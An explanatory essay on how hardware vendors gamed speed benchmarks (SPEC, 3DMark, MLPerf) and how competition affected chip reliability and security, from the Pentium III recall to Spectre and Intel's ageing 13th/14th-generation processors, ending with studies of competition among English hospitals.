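In the 1980s a computer maker could advertise its machines' speed on whichever test suited it best. In 1988 four competitors, Apollo Computer, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS Computer Systems and Sun Microsystems, formed a non-profit organisation, SPEC, to write common tests. Tech Monitor reported at the time that a trade newspaper, *Electronic Engineering Times*, was helping to organise it. John Mashey, one of the founders, says in SPEC's history that they formed it because performance engineers were "sick of being hassled with dumb benchmarks".

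The organisation is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC. *What is SPEC?*, a description from January 1990, lists 16 member companies, including IBM, Intel and Motorola. By then SPEC had released its first suite, which had ten programs. The members had a selfish reason to cooperate. If buyers disbelieve every speed claim, a company with a faster computer can't charge more for it, and a common test lets buyers see how fast each computer is.

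SPEC scores a computer on each program by dividing the time a reference machine takes by the time the tested computer takes. In SPEC's example, a program that plays the board game Othello takes 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and about 2,956 on the tested computer, which gives a score of 12.70. The tester, usually the computer's maker, runs the whole suite three times and reports the median, or runs it twice and reports the slower result. SPEC's tools also check the programs' answers, so a computer can't earn a score with wrong ones.

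The overall score is the geometric mean of the separate ratios, which means multiplying all n of them and taking the nth root. For example, ratios of 2, 4 and 8 multiply to 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. One advantage is that the comparison between two computers is the same whichever reference machine SPEC picks.

With a geometric mean, the same percentage gain in speed also raises the overall score equally on every program. In a suite of ten, doubling the speed of any one program raises the score by about 7 per cent. A vendor seeking a better score will therefore look for the program that is easiest to speed up, which may not be one its customers care about.

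### One line of code in matrix300

SPEC distributes its benchmarks as source code, which a compiler translates into instructions for a particular processor, so a SPEC score measures the compiler as well as the chip. The 1989 suite included an easy target, matrix300, which only multiplied matrices and spent 99 per cent of its time on a single line of code. According to the textbook section *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, several companies bought or developed special compiler technology to speed it up.

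They used a technique called blocking. A processor keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast memory called a cache. Multiplying two 300-by-300 matrices uses each of their numbers 300 times, but if a program works along whole rows and columns, other numbers have often replaced a number in the cache by the time the program needs it again. The processor must then fetch it from main memory, which is much slower. With blocking, the program divides the matrices into small squares that fit in the cache and does as much work as it can on each before moving on. This gives the same answers with far fewer fetches from main memory.

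In 1991, a compiler with blocking made matrix300 run more than nine times faster on an IBM workstation. Of the other nine programs, only nasa7, which also works on matrices, changed noticeably. With this compiler, the workstation ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the reference machine, a VAX-11/780, and the other programs about 30 to 140 times as fast.

In a suite of ten programs, a ninefold gain on one raises the geometric mean by about 25 per cent. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would have thought the computer was a quarter faster, when most programs ran exactly as before. But blocking is a sound technique that helps people who multiply large matrices. The suite was more at fault, because it gave a tenth of its weight to one line of code. SPEC had also included matrix300 partly to exercise the memory system, and blocking removed most of the memory traffic. SPEC dropped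 matrix300 from its 1992 suite.

### How compilers wore out eqntott

The program eqntott lasted a little longer. Reinhold Weicker, then vice chairman of SPEC's steering committee for these benchmarks, explained its retirement in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (1995). He reported that eqntott spent between 79 and 85 per cent of its time in one small routine, which compares two lists of numbers pair by pair and stops at the first difference. SPEC knew this when it kept the program for the 1992 suite, but expected that no compiler could make the routine trivial.

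Compiler writers found several ways to speed up the loop. Some compilers inserted an early check that skips to the next pair when two numbers are equal. Some copied the body of the loop several times, which gave them a longer stretch of code to optimise. Others fetched two or four numbers at once, since each was only 16 bits long.

All of these can be legitimate. Copying loops helps many programs, but the wider fetch helps only programs with similar data, and it helped eqntott more than most. Weicker warned that an unusually high score on one program, or machine code that looks handwritten, suggests improper tuning but doesn't prove it. He proposed asking whether the compiler still produces correct code for every other program, and whether it speeds up programs that are similar but not identical to the benchmark.

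Testers can answer the second question by making a near-copy of the benchmark, with small changes but the same amount of work, and checking whether the compiler treats it the same way. If the gain disappears, the compiler was probably recognising the benchmark rather than a common kind of code. Christopher Glaeser of the company Nullstone published near-copies of eqntott, though Weicker called the method "more of an art".

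SPEC's members disagreed about whether SPEC should rule on particular optimisations, but they agreed unanimously that a program with such a hot spot gives vendors a bad incentive, and they left eqntott out of the 1995 suite. SPEC also reserved the right to drop a compromised program before its suite expired.

Retiring a suite limits how long vendors can benefit from tuning to it. SPEC replaced its processor suite in 1992, 1995, late 1999, 2006, 2017 and 2026. The gaps have grown from three years to about ten, which gives compiler writers much more time to tune for the same programs. SPEC announced the latest suite on 5 May 2026 and said it would stop accepting results for the 2017 suite six months later.

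### Base and peak results

Vendors could also raise their scores by choosing compiler settings separately for each program. By the end of 1993, one vendor was using 18 settings for a single program in the 1992 suite, and a different set for each of the suite's 20 programs. Few customers would spend weeks doing the same for their own software.

Some compiler flags were unsafe for code other than the benchmark. For example, a program may have two names for the same place in memory, write a new bank balance under one name, and then read the balance under the other. If a flag tells the compiler to assume that two names never share a place, the program may keep using the old balance. A benchmark that never uses two names this way runs faster with the flag and still gives the right answers, but a customer's program may crash or give wrong ones. A vendor could gain points by removing a protection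 that only its customers needed, much as an AI lab might gain by skipping a safety test that no published score reflects.

SPEC's remedy was to have two scores, base and peak. For base, the vendor must use the same compiler flags, in the same order, for all programs in a suite that share a programming language, except for approved settings that a program needs to run. SPEC bars unsafe flags from base, along with feedback-directed optimisation, in which the compiler uses data from a practice run of the program to optimise the final version. Peak allows practice runs and separate tuning for each program. Vendors must disclose base but may leave out peak.

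A research centre that runs one weather model all year may find the peak score informative, because it has the resources to tune that model. An ordinary business will learn more from the base score. A large difference between the two scores is a sign that the computer needs a lot of tuning to reach its best speed.

Scores are easier to check because vendors must describe the hardware, software and settings in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. The components must also be documented, supported products that customers can get, so a vendor can't use a compiler available only to its own engineers.

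A committee made up largely of competitors reviews results before they appear on SPEC's website. SPEC (2026) lists AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and Nvidia among the companies on the processor committee, and each has the expertise and the motive to question a rival's score. But a vendor may publish a result elsewhere without this review, provided that the result follows SPEC's rules. SPEC employs no independent auditor and says in its rules that it assumes testers are honest.

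### Intel's compiler and the rule of 2026

These checks didn't stop Intel's compiler from favouring one program for about two years. In 2024 SPEC attached a note to more than 2,600 results from its 2017 suite, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. Most came from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of the code and data of xalancbmk, a program that converts documents between formats. SPEC left the old results in its database for reference but refused to publish new ones that used the optimisation.

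Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9 per cent. If the whole gain came from one program in a suite of ten, that program would have to run about 2.4 times as fast.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the effect by comparing two servers. A Dell server with newer, faster-clocked Intel chips and a later compiler beat an older HPE server on nine of the ten programs. It was clearly slower on the tenth, xalancbmk, for which the HPE server had the special optimisation. According to the site, Intel had removed the optimisation from its compiler before SPEC added the note. Anyone who had chosen a server based on those scores learned about the problem only after buying it.

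SPEC's more detailed rules for its 2026 suite ban "benchmark specials", methods that are "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" and don't reasonably apply to independently written programs. The committee applies the following tests.

- A method counts as a benchmark special if it is triggered by information specific to SPEC, such as a program's name, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if the method depends on information that its makers could have obtained only from the benchmark.
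- A vendor can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written piece of real-world code by more than 1.75 per cent. The comparison uses the median of ten runs with the method on and off.
- If the evidence points both ways, or neither, the committee uses its judgement. It considers, for instance, whether the conditions that trigger the method are too specific for any real program to meet them.

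The 1.75 per cent test is easy to pass. An optimisation that makes one real program 2 per cent faster would pass even if it makes a benchmark 50 per cent faster. Blocking would surely pass too, although it once distorted the score more than Intel's optimisation did. The ban therefore excludes optimisations that help almost no other programs, but it can't ensure that a benchmark score represents performance on real programs.

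SPEC relies on its choice of programs for that. The committee considered more than 70 applications for the 2026 suites and turned 38 of them into 52 benchmarks, including a Python interpreter and a chess engine. It divided these into four suites of 12 to 14, so doubling the speed of one program now raises a suite's score by 5 to 6 per cent.

### ATI and the game that became Quack

Graphics cards depend on a driver, a program that translates a game's instructions into instructions for the card. In 2001 reviewers judged cards largely by how many frames per second they could draw in the game Quake III. The website HardOCP replaced every "Quake" with "Quack" in a copy of the game's program file. Neowin reported that the renamed game ran about 15 per cent slower on the same computer, with the same ATI Radeon 8500 card and driver. When the driver detected the original name, it reduced the quality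 of the game's textures, the images that cover surfaces.

The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that players often trade picture quality for speed themselves and that the difference became obvious only when a picture was enlarged to four times its size. Every owner also received the same driver as the reviewers. On this view, the real mistake was judging a card by one game and by frame rate alone. But ATI had made the trade without telling anyone, so reviewers were comparing frame rates measured at different levels of picture quality.

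ATI's engineers also seem to have done plenty of useful work. Within weeks, the company released a driver that restored the picture quality. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that the card's picture quality now matched that of Nvidia's rival GeForce3 and that the two cards were within 4 per cent of each other in speed. ATI said its improvements now worked in every game built on the same software as Quake III.

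### Eight detections in 3DMark03

A Finnish company, Futuremark, sold a benchmark called 3DMark that drew game-like scenes written for the purpose. In a critique that Beyond3D quoted, Nvidia objected that one test in the 2003 version used a flight simulator, a genre with about 1 per cent of the market, and that most of the picture was plain sky. Nvidia had also left Futuremark's development programme, whose members paid for early access to new tests.

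Some of the remaining members then noticed oddities in how Nvidia's cards drew the scenes. Their version of 3DMark03 let them move the camera freely, whereas the camera in the public version always followed the same path. When they turned the camera away from that path, part of the sky was missing.

Futuremark's *Audit Report* (23 May 2003) identified eight ways in which Nvidia's drivers detected parts of the test. In one scene the driver cut off the sky just outside the standard camera's view. In others it skipped the usual step of erasing the previous frame, because new objects would cover the old ones. It also replaced Futuremark's program for drawing water with one that produced a similar but not identical picture and more than doubled the frame rate on some systems.

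Futuremark confirmed this with near-copies, as SPEC's critics had done with eqntott. Swapping two storage locations in a piece of code often defeated the detection without changing the picture or the work. One Nvidia card's score then fell from 5,806 points to 4,679. Futuremark called this a 24.1 per cent drop, but it was a 19.4 per cent drop. The detections had raised the clean score by 24.1 per cent.

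ATI's driver had also detected one of the scenes, and its card's score fell by 1.9 per cent. ATI admitted the tuning. In The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03*, a spokesman says the company only reordered instructions to suit its chip, with mathematically identical results, but would remove the changes to avoid doubts about its scores. The reporter adds that both companies had rigged drivers at various times, particularly when they felt they had lost the lead. That is one reporter's impression, but it fits the models in which a contestant who has fallen behind takes more risks.

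Less than two weeks after the audit, Futuremark withdrew the accusation. In a joint statement with Nvidia, published by the German site Hartware, Futuremark called Nvidia's driver design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". It said modern graphics chips differed so much that each had its own best way of drawing a scene, and that future benchmarks might need separate code for each manufacturer.

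This argument had some merit. Nvidia worked with game developers to tune their games to its chips, so a test without such tuning could understate the speed players would get. That might justify a faster way to draw water, but not cutting off the sky, which works only if the camera's path is known in advance. In a game, the player can point the camera anywhere.

Futuremark stopped using the word "cheat" but kept its fix, a new version of 3DMark03 that the drivers couldn't recognise. Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims* reports tests by the technology site ZDNet in which Nvidia's newest hardware scored 14 to 22 per cent lower on the new version but still matched ATI's best card at higher picture quality.

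Nvidia rejoined the development programme in August. In September, after months of talks with manufacturers, Futuremark (2003) published guidelines that prohibited drivers from detecting 3DMark or using data collected from it. General optimisations remained acceptable if they kept the picture mathematically consistent with a reference version. The guidelines therefore banned both the practice that Futuremark had excused in June and ATI's harmless reordering.

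### What money and powers explain

Futuremark's funding readily explains its retreat. According to the audit, hardware makers helped to pay for 3DMark by joining the development programme. The Register's *FutureMark* suggests that the company couldn't risk antagonising a firm like Nvidia, and notes that lawyers on both sides seemed to have won concessions. But Futuremark needed reviewers and computer makers to trust its scores, which may be why it kept the repair.

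SPEC also takes money from vendors. It relies on income from its members and from licences, which cost new commercial customers $3,000 for the 2026 suites. Intel sits on the committee responsible for the benchmark results that SPEC marked in 2024. SPEC didn't withdraw that ruling, so vendor funding alone doesn't determine whether a benchmark organization gives in to vendors.

A benchmark's maker is probably harder for any one funder to pressure when it has many funders. SPEC has more than 120 members, many of them competitors, so a member who threatens to leave can expect little sympathy from the rest. Futuremark's programme had 16 members in August 2003 (Futuremark, 2003), but Nvidia and ATI mattered most to a graphics test. If either stayed out and told the public to ignore 3DMark, the test lost much of its value.

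SPEC's powers were also clearer than Futuremark's. SPEC's licence requires anyone who publishes its scores to follow the rules or label their figures as estimates. SPEC can demand a new run, remove a program or mark a result as non-compliant. It could rule on Intel's compiler under an existing rule without proving that anyone meant to cheat. Futuremark published its guidelines for drivers four months after it accused Nvidia of cheating.

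Two disputes are too few to tell these explanations apart, and SPEC's was the easier one because Intel had already changed its compiler. It is also hard to know how many cases a committee of competitors settles quietly or misses.

3DMark's current owner, UL Solutions, has stronger sanctions than Futuremark used in 2003. *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) describes how UL Solutions tested two phone models with the public app and with a private copy under another name. Scores from the public app were up to 24 per cent higher. The phones had recognised the app and switched to a faster mode, in which parts of the surface exceeded 50°C. UL Solutions removed both models from its rankings. The maker told Android Authority that users should decide how to balance power and heat, but UL Solutions had found no way to turn the faster mode off while 3DMark was running.

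UL Solutions still takes money from the hardware industry for its benchmark. *Announcing our next generation 3DMark GPU Benchmark and its first sponsor* (2026) names Thermal Grizzly, which makes cooling products, as the first sponsor. Thermal Grizzly's products aren't in the rankings, so it has less to gain from lenient enforcement than Nvidia had. But removing two phones from a list is a much smaller step than accusing one of the two main makers of graphics cards.

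### MLPerf and chips for AI

MLPerf is the corresponding contest for AI hardware. The consortium MLCommons runs it, with one set of tests for training AI models and others for using them. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy, so a company can't improve its time by training a worse model.

The contest has two divisions. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, companies in the closed division must use the same model as the reference version, which makes it easier to compare the hardware and basic software. In the open division, they may change the model. SPEC's base and peak scores similarly separate a controlled comparison from a freer one, but even in the closed division companies may rewrite the software for their own chips.

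Luck also affects training time, because the same model may reach the target sooner on one run than another. MLCommons averages several runs and corrects results that needed fewer passes through the data than the reference version would. Results still vary by roughly 2.5 per cent either way for image tests and 5 per cent for the others. A lead of 3 per cent may therefore be due to chance, although a company can still advertise it as a win.

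The contest was thriving in late 2026. In the MLPerf training round of 16 November, Nvidia came first on every test. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that only Nvidia's platform had results on all of them. Rivals can avoid losing a test by skipping it, but their absence also makes the winner's sweep less impressive. Google (2026) published ten results in the same round, some on its own chips and some on Nvidia's.

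Nvidia faced stronger competition in September's tests of chips running trained models. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), AMD came first on the DeepSeek R1 model with a cluster of 512 chips, while Nvidia entered its GB300 and GB200 chips in groups of 288. Nvidia led on another model, GPT-OSS 120B, with groups of 72 and 8 chips. Each company could truthfully advertise a first place, but a buyer would need to check how many chips each result took.

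Better software alone also raised Nvidia's scores by up to 1.6 times over the previous version of the tests. This tuning can benefit customers because the tests use published models that many customers run. Much of the benefit will disappear if the tests keep a model after customers have switched to others. One of September's tests used Llama 2 70B, which was released in 2023.

### How much of the progress was real

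The known cases of gaming changed scores by very different amounts, and users didn't always come away with nothing.

| Case | Gain in the score | Effect for users |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking in matrix300, 1991 | About 25%, from this program alone | Faster work on large matrices, little change elsewhere |
| ATI driver for Quake III, 2001 | About 18% | More speed in that game, with poorer textures |
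| Nvidia driver for 3DMark03, 2003 | 24.1% | None from the tricks that relied on a fixed camera path |
| ATI driver for 3DMark03, 2003 | 1.9% | None, since it applied only to the benchmark |
| Intel compiler, 2022–2023 | About 9% | Little, since few other programs could use the optimisation |
| REDMAGIC phones, 2026 | Up to 24% | The speed was available in a hotter optional mode |

These gains are small compared with the progress of the hardware. Even on programs that blocking didn't help, the IBM workstation of 1991 was at least 30 times as fast as the VAX, a computer from the late 1970s. The longest program in SPEC's 1992 suite executed 10.2 billion instructions, and the longest in its 1999 suite executed 546.7 billion. SPEC probably lengthened its tests so much because computers had become far faster. Competition on benchmarks was only one cause of that progress, but the scores were mostly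 reliable, so engineers and buyers could use them to see which designs worked.

The same gains are large compared with the differences between rivals. ATI's and Nvidia's cards were within 4 per cent of each other once the driver rendered Quake III properly, and a false gain of 18 per cent is more than enough to reverse their order. A buyer replacing a five-year-old computer would have got a much faster one whichever score was inflated, but could easily have picked the worse of two new ones.

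In several of these cases, vendors raised their scores by sacrificing something the benchmark didn't measure, such as sharp textures, a cool phone or a compiler that is safe for other people's code. Benchmark organizations responded by making the missing quality a condition of the score. SPEC checks a program's answers, Futuremark required the rendered image to stay the same, and MLCommons sets a target accuracy. This works well when a tester can check the quality during the same run. A SPEC run takes hours, which is too short to show how often a chip will fail over several years, and the score doesn't measure whether an attacker can use a flaw in the chip to read private data.

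## What competition on speed did to chips' reliability and security, 1999–2024

Processors became much faster during these benchmark contests, but that doesn't prove rivalry was the reason. Rivalry may also have made the chips less reliable and less secure.

### Would Intel have slowed down without AMD?

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied PC processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold 95 per cent of them. The chips' speed doubled about every seven quarters. To estimate what would have happened without AMD, Goettler and Gordon built a model of the market. Each quarter, the firms in the model set their prices and research budgets, and buyers decide whether to upgrade their computers. The researchers adjusted the buyers' tastes and the firms' skill at research until the simulated prices, market shares and rates of progress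 matched the real ones, and then ran the model without AMD.

The table shows the chance that the best chip improves by one step, about 20 per cent, in a given quarter. The last row shows what would be best for buyers and firms together.

| Market | Chance of a step each quarter | Research spending each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $1,672 million |
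| Best for society | 0.869 | $6,672 million |

Chips would have improved 4.2 per cent faster without AMD. Most PC purchases were replacements (82 per cent in 2004), so Intel would have had to keep improving its chips to sell more, even without a rival. It could also have charged about 50 per cent more, which would have made each upgrade more profitable. Buyers would still have lost about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would have cost them more than the extra speed was worth.

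Firms in Loury's patent race spend more than is best for society, but chipmakers spend far less than is best, because most of the benefit of a faster chip goes to its buyers.

The 4.2 per cent difference is small and changes sign under other assumptions. Two firms innovate faster than one if enough customers are buying for the first time, or if customers care a lot about quality and little about price. The result also depends on how easily a laggard can learn from the leader. If it learns nothing, it eventually gives up and the leader slows down, as in the patent races. If learning is very easy, a lead isn't worth much. Between these extremes, two equal firms innovate up to 11 per cent faster than a monopolist. AI labs still have many first-time customers, so they may be closer to the case where rivalry speeds up innovation.

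Goettler and Gordon measured quality by speed benchmarks alone. Their estimates therefore leave open whether AMD's presence made Intel's chips more or less reliable.

### The inverted U

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition helps innovation. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) offered a way to reconcile the two sides in *Competition and Innovation*. Using the American patents of British firms, they found an inverted U, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls.

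Their explanation is that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the firms are. Two firms with equally good products keep undercutting each other's prices until one escapes the price war by innovating. Fiercer competition makes escaping more valuable, so these firms innovate more. A firm that is behind only joins the price war when it catches up, so fiercer competition makes it innovate less.

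Competition also changes how often firms are level. When competition is mild, laggards catch up quickly and level firms have little incentive to pull ahead, so most industries are level and a little more competition speeds them up. When it is fierce, most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition slows them down. The British data also fitted two further predictions, that the gap between leaders and followers widens with competition and that the inverted U is steeper where firms are closer together.

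The theory assumes that a leader never innovates, which seems implausible for Intel. When Goettler and Gordon let leaders innovate in a version of their model where products don't last, fiercer competition made the leader work harder and the inverted U disappeared. With durable products, even the laggard worked harder. They did find a different inverted U, between the share of the market closed to AMD and the pace of progress, which was fastest when Intel had half the market to itself. AMD had accused Intel of shutting it out of part of the actual market, and Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims.

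Competition can also increase in more than one way. Goettler and Gordon cite work by the economist Xavier Vives in which firms innovate less when they have more rivals, but more when customers can more easily substitute one product for another. A fourth AI lab could therefore reduce innovation, while a third lab could increase it by making its models easier to substitute for the leaders'.

### The Pentium III that ran too fast

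A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. By 2000, it was a selling point. Shimpi (2000) wrote in *Intel's 1.13GHz CPU Recalled* on AnandTech that computer makers found a 1.13 GHz machine easier to sell than a 1 GHz one because it was "obviously faster". On 31 July, when AMD's best chip ran at 1 GHz, Intel (2000) announced a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, calling it the world's highest-performance PC processor.

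Signals inside a chip must reach their destination before the next step begins, and going from 1 GHz to 1.13 GHz leaves them about 12 per cent less time. A higher voltage makes the circuits switch faster, and heat generally slows them. Tom's Hardware's *Latest Update On Intel's 1.13 GHz Pentium III* describes how Intel raised the voltage from 1.7 to 1.8 volts, required heavy cooling and lowered the maximum permitted temperature. Hobbyists do much the same to run a chip faster than its maker recommends. Intel had used up most of the margin between normal operation and failure.

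AnandTech's sample of the 1.13 GHz Pentium III passed the site's usual tests, but three other samples failed to compile Linux, a long and demanding job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz*. Krewell (2000), in *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III*, adds that reviewers also couldn't complete SYSmark 2000, the benchmark Intel had used to advertise the chip. In this case a benchmark helped expose the fault, because a computer that crashes during the test doesn't get a score.

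Intel recalled the chip after four weeks. Few people were affected, because Intel had shipped it to only "a handful" of customers, according to a spokesman quoted in *Intel Recalls Fast Chip Fast* (2000). IBM had sold computers with it, while Dell heard about the problem in time. Krewell thought the direct cost to Intel was negligible, because it could sell the same chips as 1 GHz models. The embarrassment was probably worse, as AMD had introduced a 1.1 GHz chip the day before news of the recall. The reviewer at Tom's Hardware says Intel retaliated against the site by leaving it out of its Pentium 4 announcements.

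The evidence that competition caused the fault is fairly good. Intel had not planned or designed the Pentium III to run at this speed, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel Recalls 113GHz Pentium* (2000). It launched the chip just when it needed one faster than AMD's. No internal Intel document confirms the motive in these accounts, but it is hard to think of another reason for the hurry. Competition from AMD probably also made it harder for Intel to leave a faulty chip on sale.

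### Two decades of Spectre and Meltdown

A processor may have to wait hundreds of steps for a number to arrive from memory. With speculative execution, it predicts what the program will do next and starts that work while it waits. If the prediction is right, the processor has saved time. If not, it throws the work away. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this discarded work can harm security, and explained that engineers had assumed it couldn't.

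Suppose a program lets outsiders read items 1 to 100 of a list, and a password is stored further along in memory. An attacker can steal the password as follows.

1. The attacker asks for valid items many times, until the processor comes to expect valid requests.
2. The attacker asks for "item 5,000", which is really a character of the password. The length of the list is slow to arrive, so the processor guesses that the request is valid and reads the character.
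3. Still guessing, it uses the character to choose one of 256 places in memory, and copies the contents of that place into its cache.
4. The length of the list arrives. The processor rejects the request and discards its work, but leaves the copy in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the character.

This is a Spectre attack. In Meltdown, a related attack, a program reads the operating system's memory in the short time before the processor blocks it.

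A buyer had no way of noticing either flaw. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, warns that an attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs, and the discoverers didn't know whether anyone had already carried one out. They believed Meltdown could affect nearly every Intel processor since 1995. *Vendors Scramble to Fix Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities* (Feldman, 2018) reports that Google researchers found the flaws in June 2017 and that the public learned of them the following January. That was more than 22 years after the first vulnerable chips came out. The people at risk included many who had never chosen a processor, such as customers of a company that kept its records on a rented server.

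Early estimates of how much the fixes slowed computers ranged from less than 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) measured the slowdown on several generations of processors. For work that constantly calls on the operating system, it fell from over 30 per cent on older chips to under 3 per cent on newer ones with built-in protections. For JavaScript, which most web pages use, it stayed at about 20 per cent. Some heavy calculations that ran inside a single program hardly slowed.

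SPEC's processor tests consist mostly of calculations like these. Feldman reports that the software company Red Hat expected scientific computing to slow by only 2 to 5 per cent, an estimate based on SPEC's 2006 suite and another test that rarely calls on the operating system. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, found that realistic scientific work could slow down significantly. So the best-known speed scores did not reveal the flaw for two decades, nor did they reflect much of the slowdown caused by fixing it.

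Intel had to write patches and redesign its chips, but it didn't have to compensate the buyers who brought a nationwide class action. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their claims. The judges accepted that security might well matter to customers, but under California law Intel had a duty to disclose only a defect "central to the product's function", and the processors had kept working. The court also rejected the complaint that Intel had kept selling the chips after it learned of the flaws. The decision sets no precedent, and in late 2023 buyers filed another suit over a later flaw called Downfall. They allege that Intel had known about it since 2018, according to Courthouse News.

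### Was rivalry to blame for Spectre?

Kocher and colleagues blame the technology industry's long focus on performance, which is different from blaming competition. The history of the PC market suggests that the difference matters.

Intel's vulnerable designs date from 1995. In Goettler and Gordon's data, Intel was then far ahead of AMD, its main PC rival, which didn't catch up until 2000, though Intel also competed with makers of workstation chips. Goettler and Gordon's model suggests that Intel would have pursued speed at least as eagerly with no rival at all, since it had to persuade people to replace chips that still worked.

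AMD, ARM and IBM, like Intel, sold chips with Spectre flaws. They competed in different markets, from phones to large business servers, but all used speculative execution. However, AMD said that Meltdown didn't affect its processors. If competitive pressure had caused Meltdown, AMD should have been at least as likely as Intel to have the flaw, because it was struggling to catch up.

Competition may still have made speculative execution hard to give up, because a company that abandoned it alone would have had to sell much slower chips than its rivals. But a monopolist would also have struggled to sell new chips that were slower than its old ones, so the difficulty more likely came from customers' demand for speed and their inability to see how much security they were giving up for it.

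### Intel chips that aged too quickly

Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors, which first went on sale in late 2022, began crashing, and the problem grew worse with use. Every chip needs a minimum voltage to run reliably at a given speed. Intel's explanation, which Hannaford gives in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, is that high voltage and heat aged a circuit that distributes the clock signal, gradually raising this minimum until the usual voltage was no longer enough.

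Intel found four causes. It corrected three of them with updates to the microcode, the built-in software that controls a processor.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Motherboards delivered more power than Intel advised | Intel's default settings |
| The top chips stayed in faster modes even when hot | Update of June 2024 |
| Chips requested high voltage too often and for too long | Update of August 2024, with a limit of 1.55 volts |
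| Chips received high voltage when idle or lightly used | Update of September 2024 |

The first two causes seem to result from the pursuit of speed. A motherboard maker can get a better review by giving the same Intel chip more power, and if the chip later fails, Intel or the chip's owner pays to replace it. The other two causes look more like mistakes. Intel found no measurable loss of speed when it compared the September update with the June one, so the extra voltage seems to have given customers almost no benefit. That comparison doesn't cover the first two remedies, which may have reduced performance. Hannaford also doesn't explain why Intel's engineers chose the original settings. The evidence that competition caused this fault is therefore weaker than for the Pentium III, and it applies to only part of the problem.

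Owners whose computers crashed could not easily tell that the processor was ageing, because a bug in a game, bad memory or a faulty graphics card can also cause crashes. Reviewers were also poorly placed to notice, because they usually test chips when they are new. Intel could examine chips that customers returned, but it did not confirm the voltage problem until July 2024. It later apologised for the delay and said the issue had been challenging to unravel. PCWorld's *Intel slapped with class action lawsuit over crashing CPU fiasco* reports on a lawsuit alleging that Intel knew about the problem by early 2023. Intel has also admitted that it found a separate, smaller manufacturing fault, involving oxidation, in 2022. Some chips with that fault may have stayed in shops until early 2024, according to 3DTested's *Intel announces an extra two years of warranty for its chips*.

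No update can repair a chip that has already aged. HotHardware's *Intel Extends Warranty For 13th/14th Gen CPUs As Stability Issues Linger* reports that Intel extended the warranty on boxed processors from three years to five but refused to recall them. Owners therefore had to notice the fault, trace it to the processor and ask for a replacement.

### A crash and a leak

The Pentium III's fault came to light after four weeks, the ageing problem after less than two years and Meltdown after 22 years. A crash interrupts the buyer's work, which gives them a reason to complain, return the chip and choose another brand next time. But a password stolen through a flaw like Meltdown may do its damage months later, with nothing to connect the theft to the processor.

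Switching brands also helps only if another brand is better. In August 2000 a customer could buy a fast AMD chip that didn't crash. In 2017 even a customer who knew about Spectre would have found it in almost every modern processor. Competition punishes a company for being worse than its rivals but does little about a weakness they all share. The same would be true of AI labs if all their models' safeguards had the same flaw.

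Once the flaws were public, chipmakers reduced the slowdown caused by the fixes. Reviewers could measure that slowdown, but protection is harder to compare. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, found that the fixes in common use, even combined, still covered only a small subset of the known variants. Engineers had proposed more complete defences with better performance, but the older fixes remained the most popular.

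## Competition and hidden quality in other markets, 1991–2025

Nobody kept a yearly record of how secure processors were, so we can't tell from the history of chips whether rivalry made them less secure. Some other markets have better records. Hospitals count deaths, for example, and New York State stores the results of its vehicle emissions tests. Researchers have used such records to compare quality under strong and weak competition.

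### Two reforms of English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) has twice made its hospitals compete, under different rules each time. Under the "internal market" of 1991, local public agencies bought care on behalf of patients and bargained with hospitals over the price. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) studied its effect on the share of heart-attack patients who died, using a design described in an earlier version by Propper and colleagues (2003). They measured competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. They could also compare periods, because the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and discouraged it after that. If competition affected death rates, the rates at hospitals with many neighbours should have diverged from those at isolated hospitals mainly while the policy was in force.

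Propper and colleagues found that where competition was stronger, waiting times were shorter but more heart-attack patients died. They concluded that hospitals facing competition had cut back on quality that nobody measured. An agency could easily see a hospital's prices and waiting lists but had few figures on how well the hospital treated people. The hospitals behaved much like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, who teach what the test covers.

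The second reform came in 2006. The government paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment and gave every patient a choice of five hospitals, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010; journal version 2013) compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform. It found that results improved more where patients had several hospitals to choose from than where they had little real choice. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

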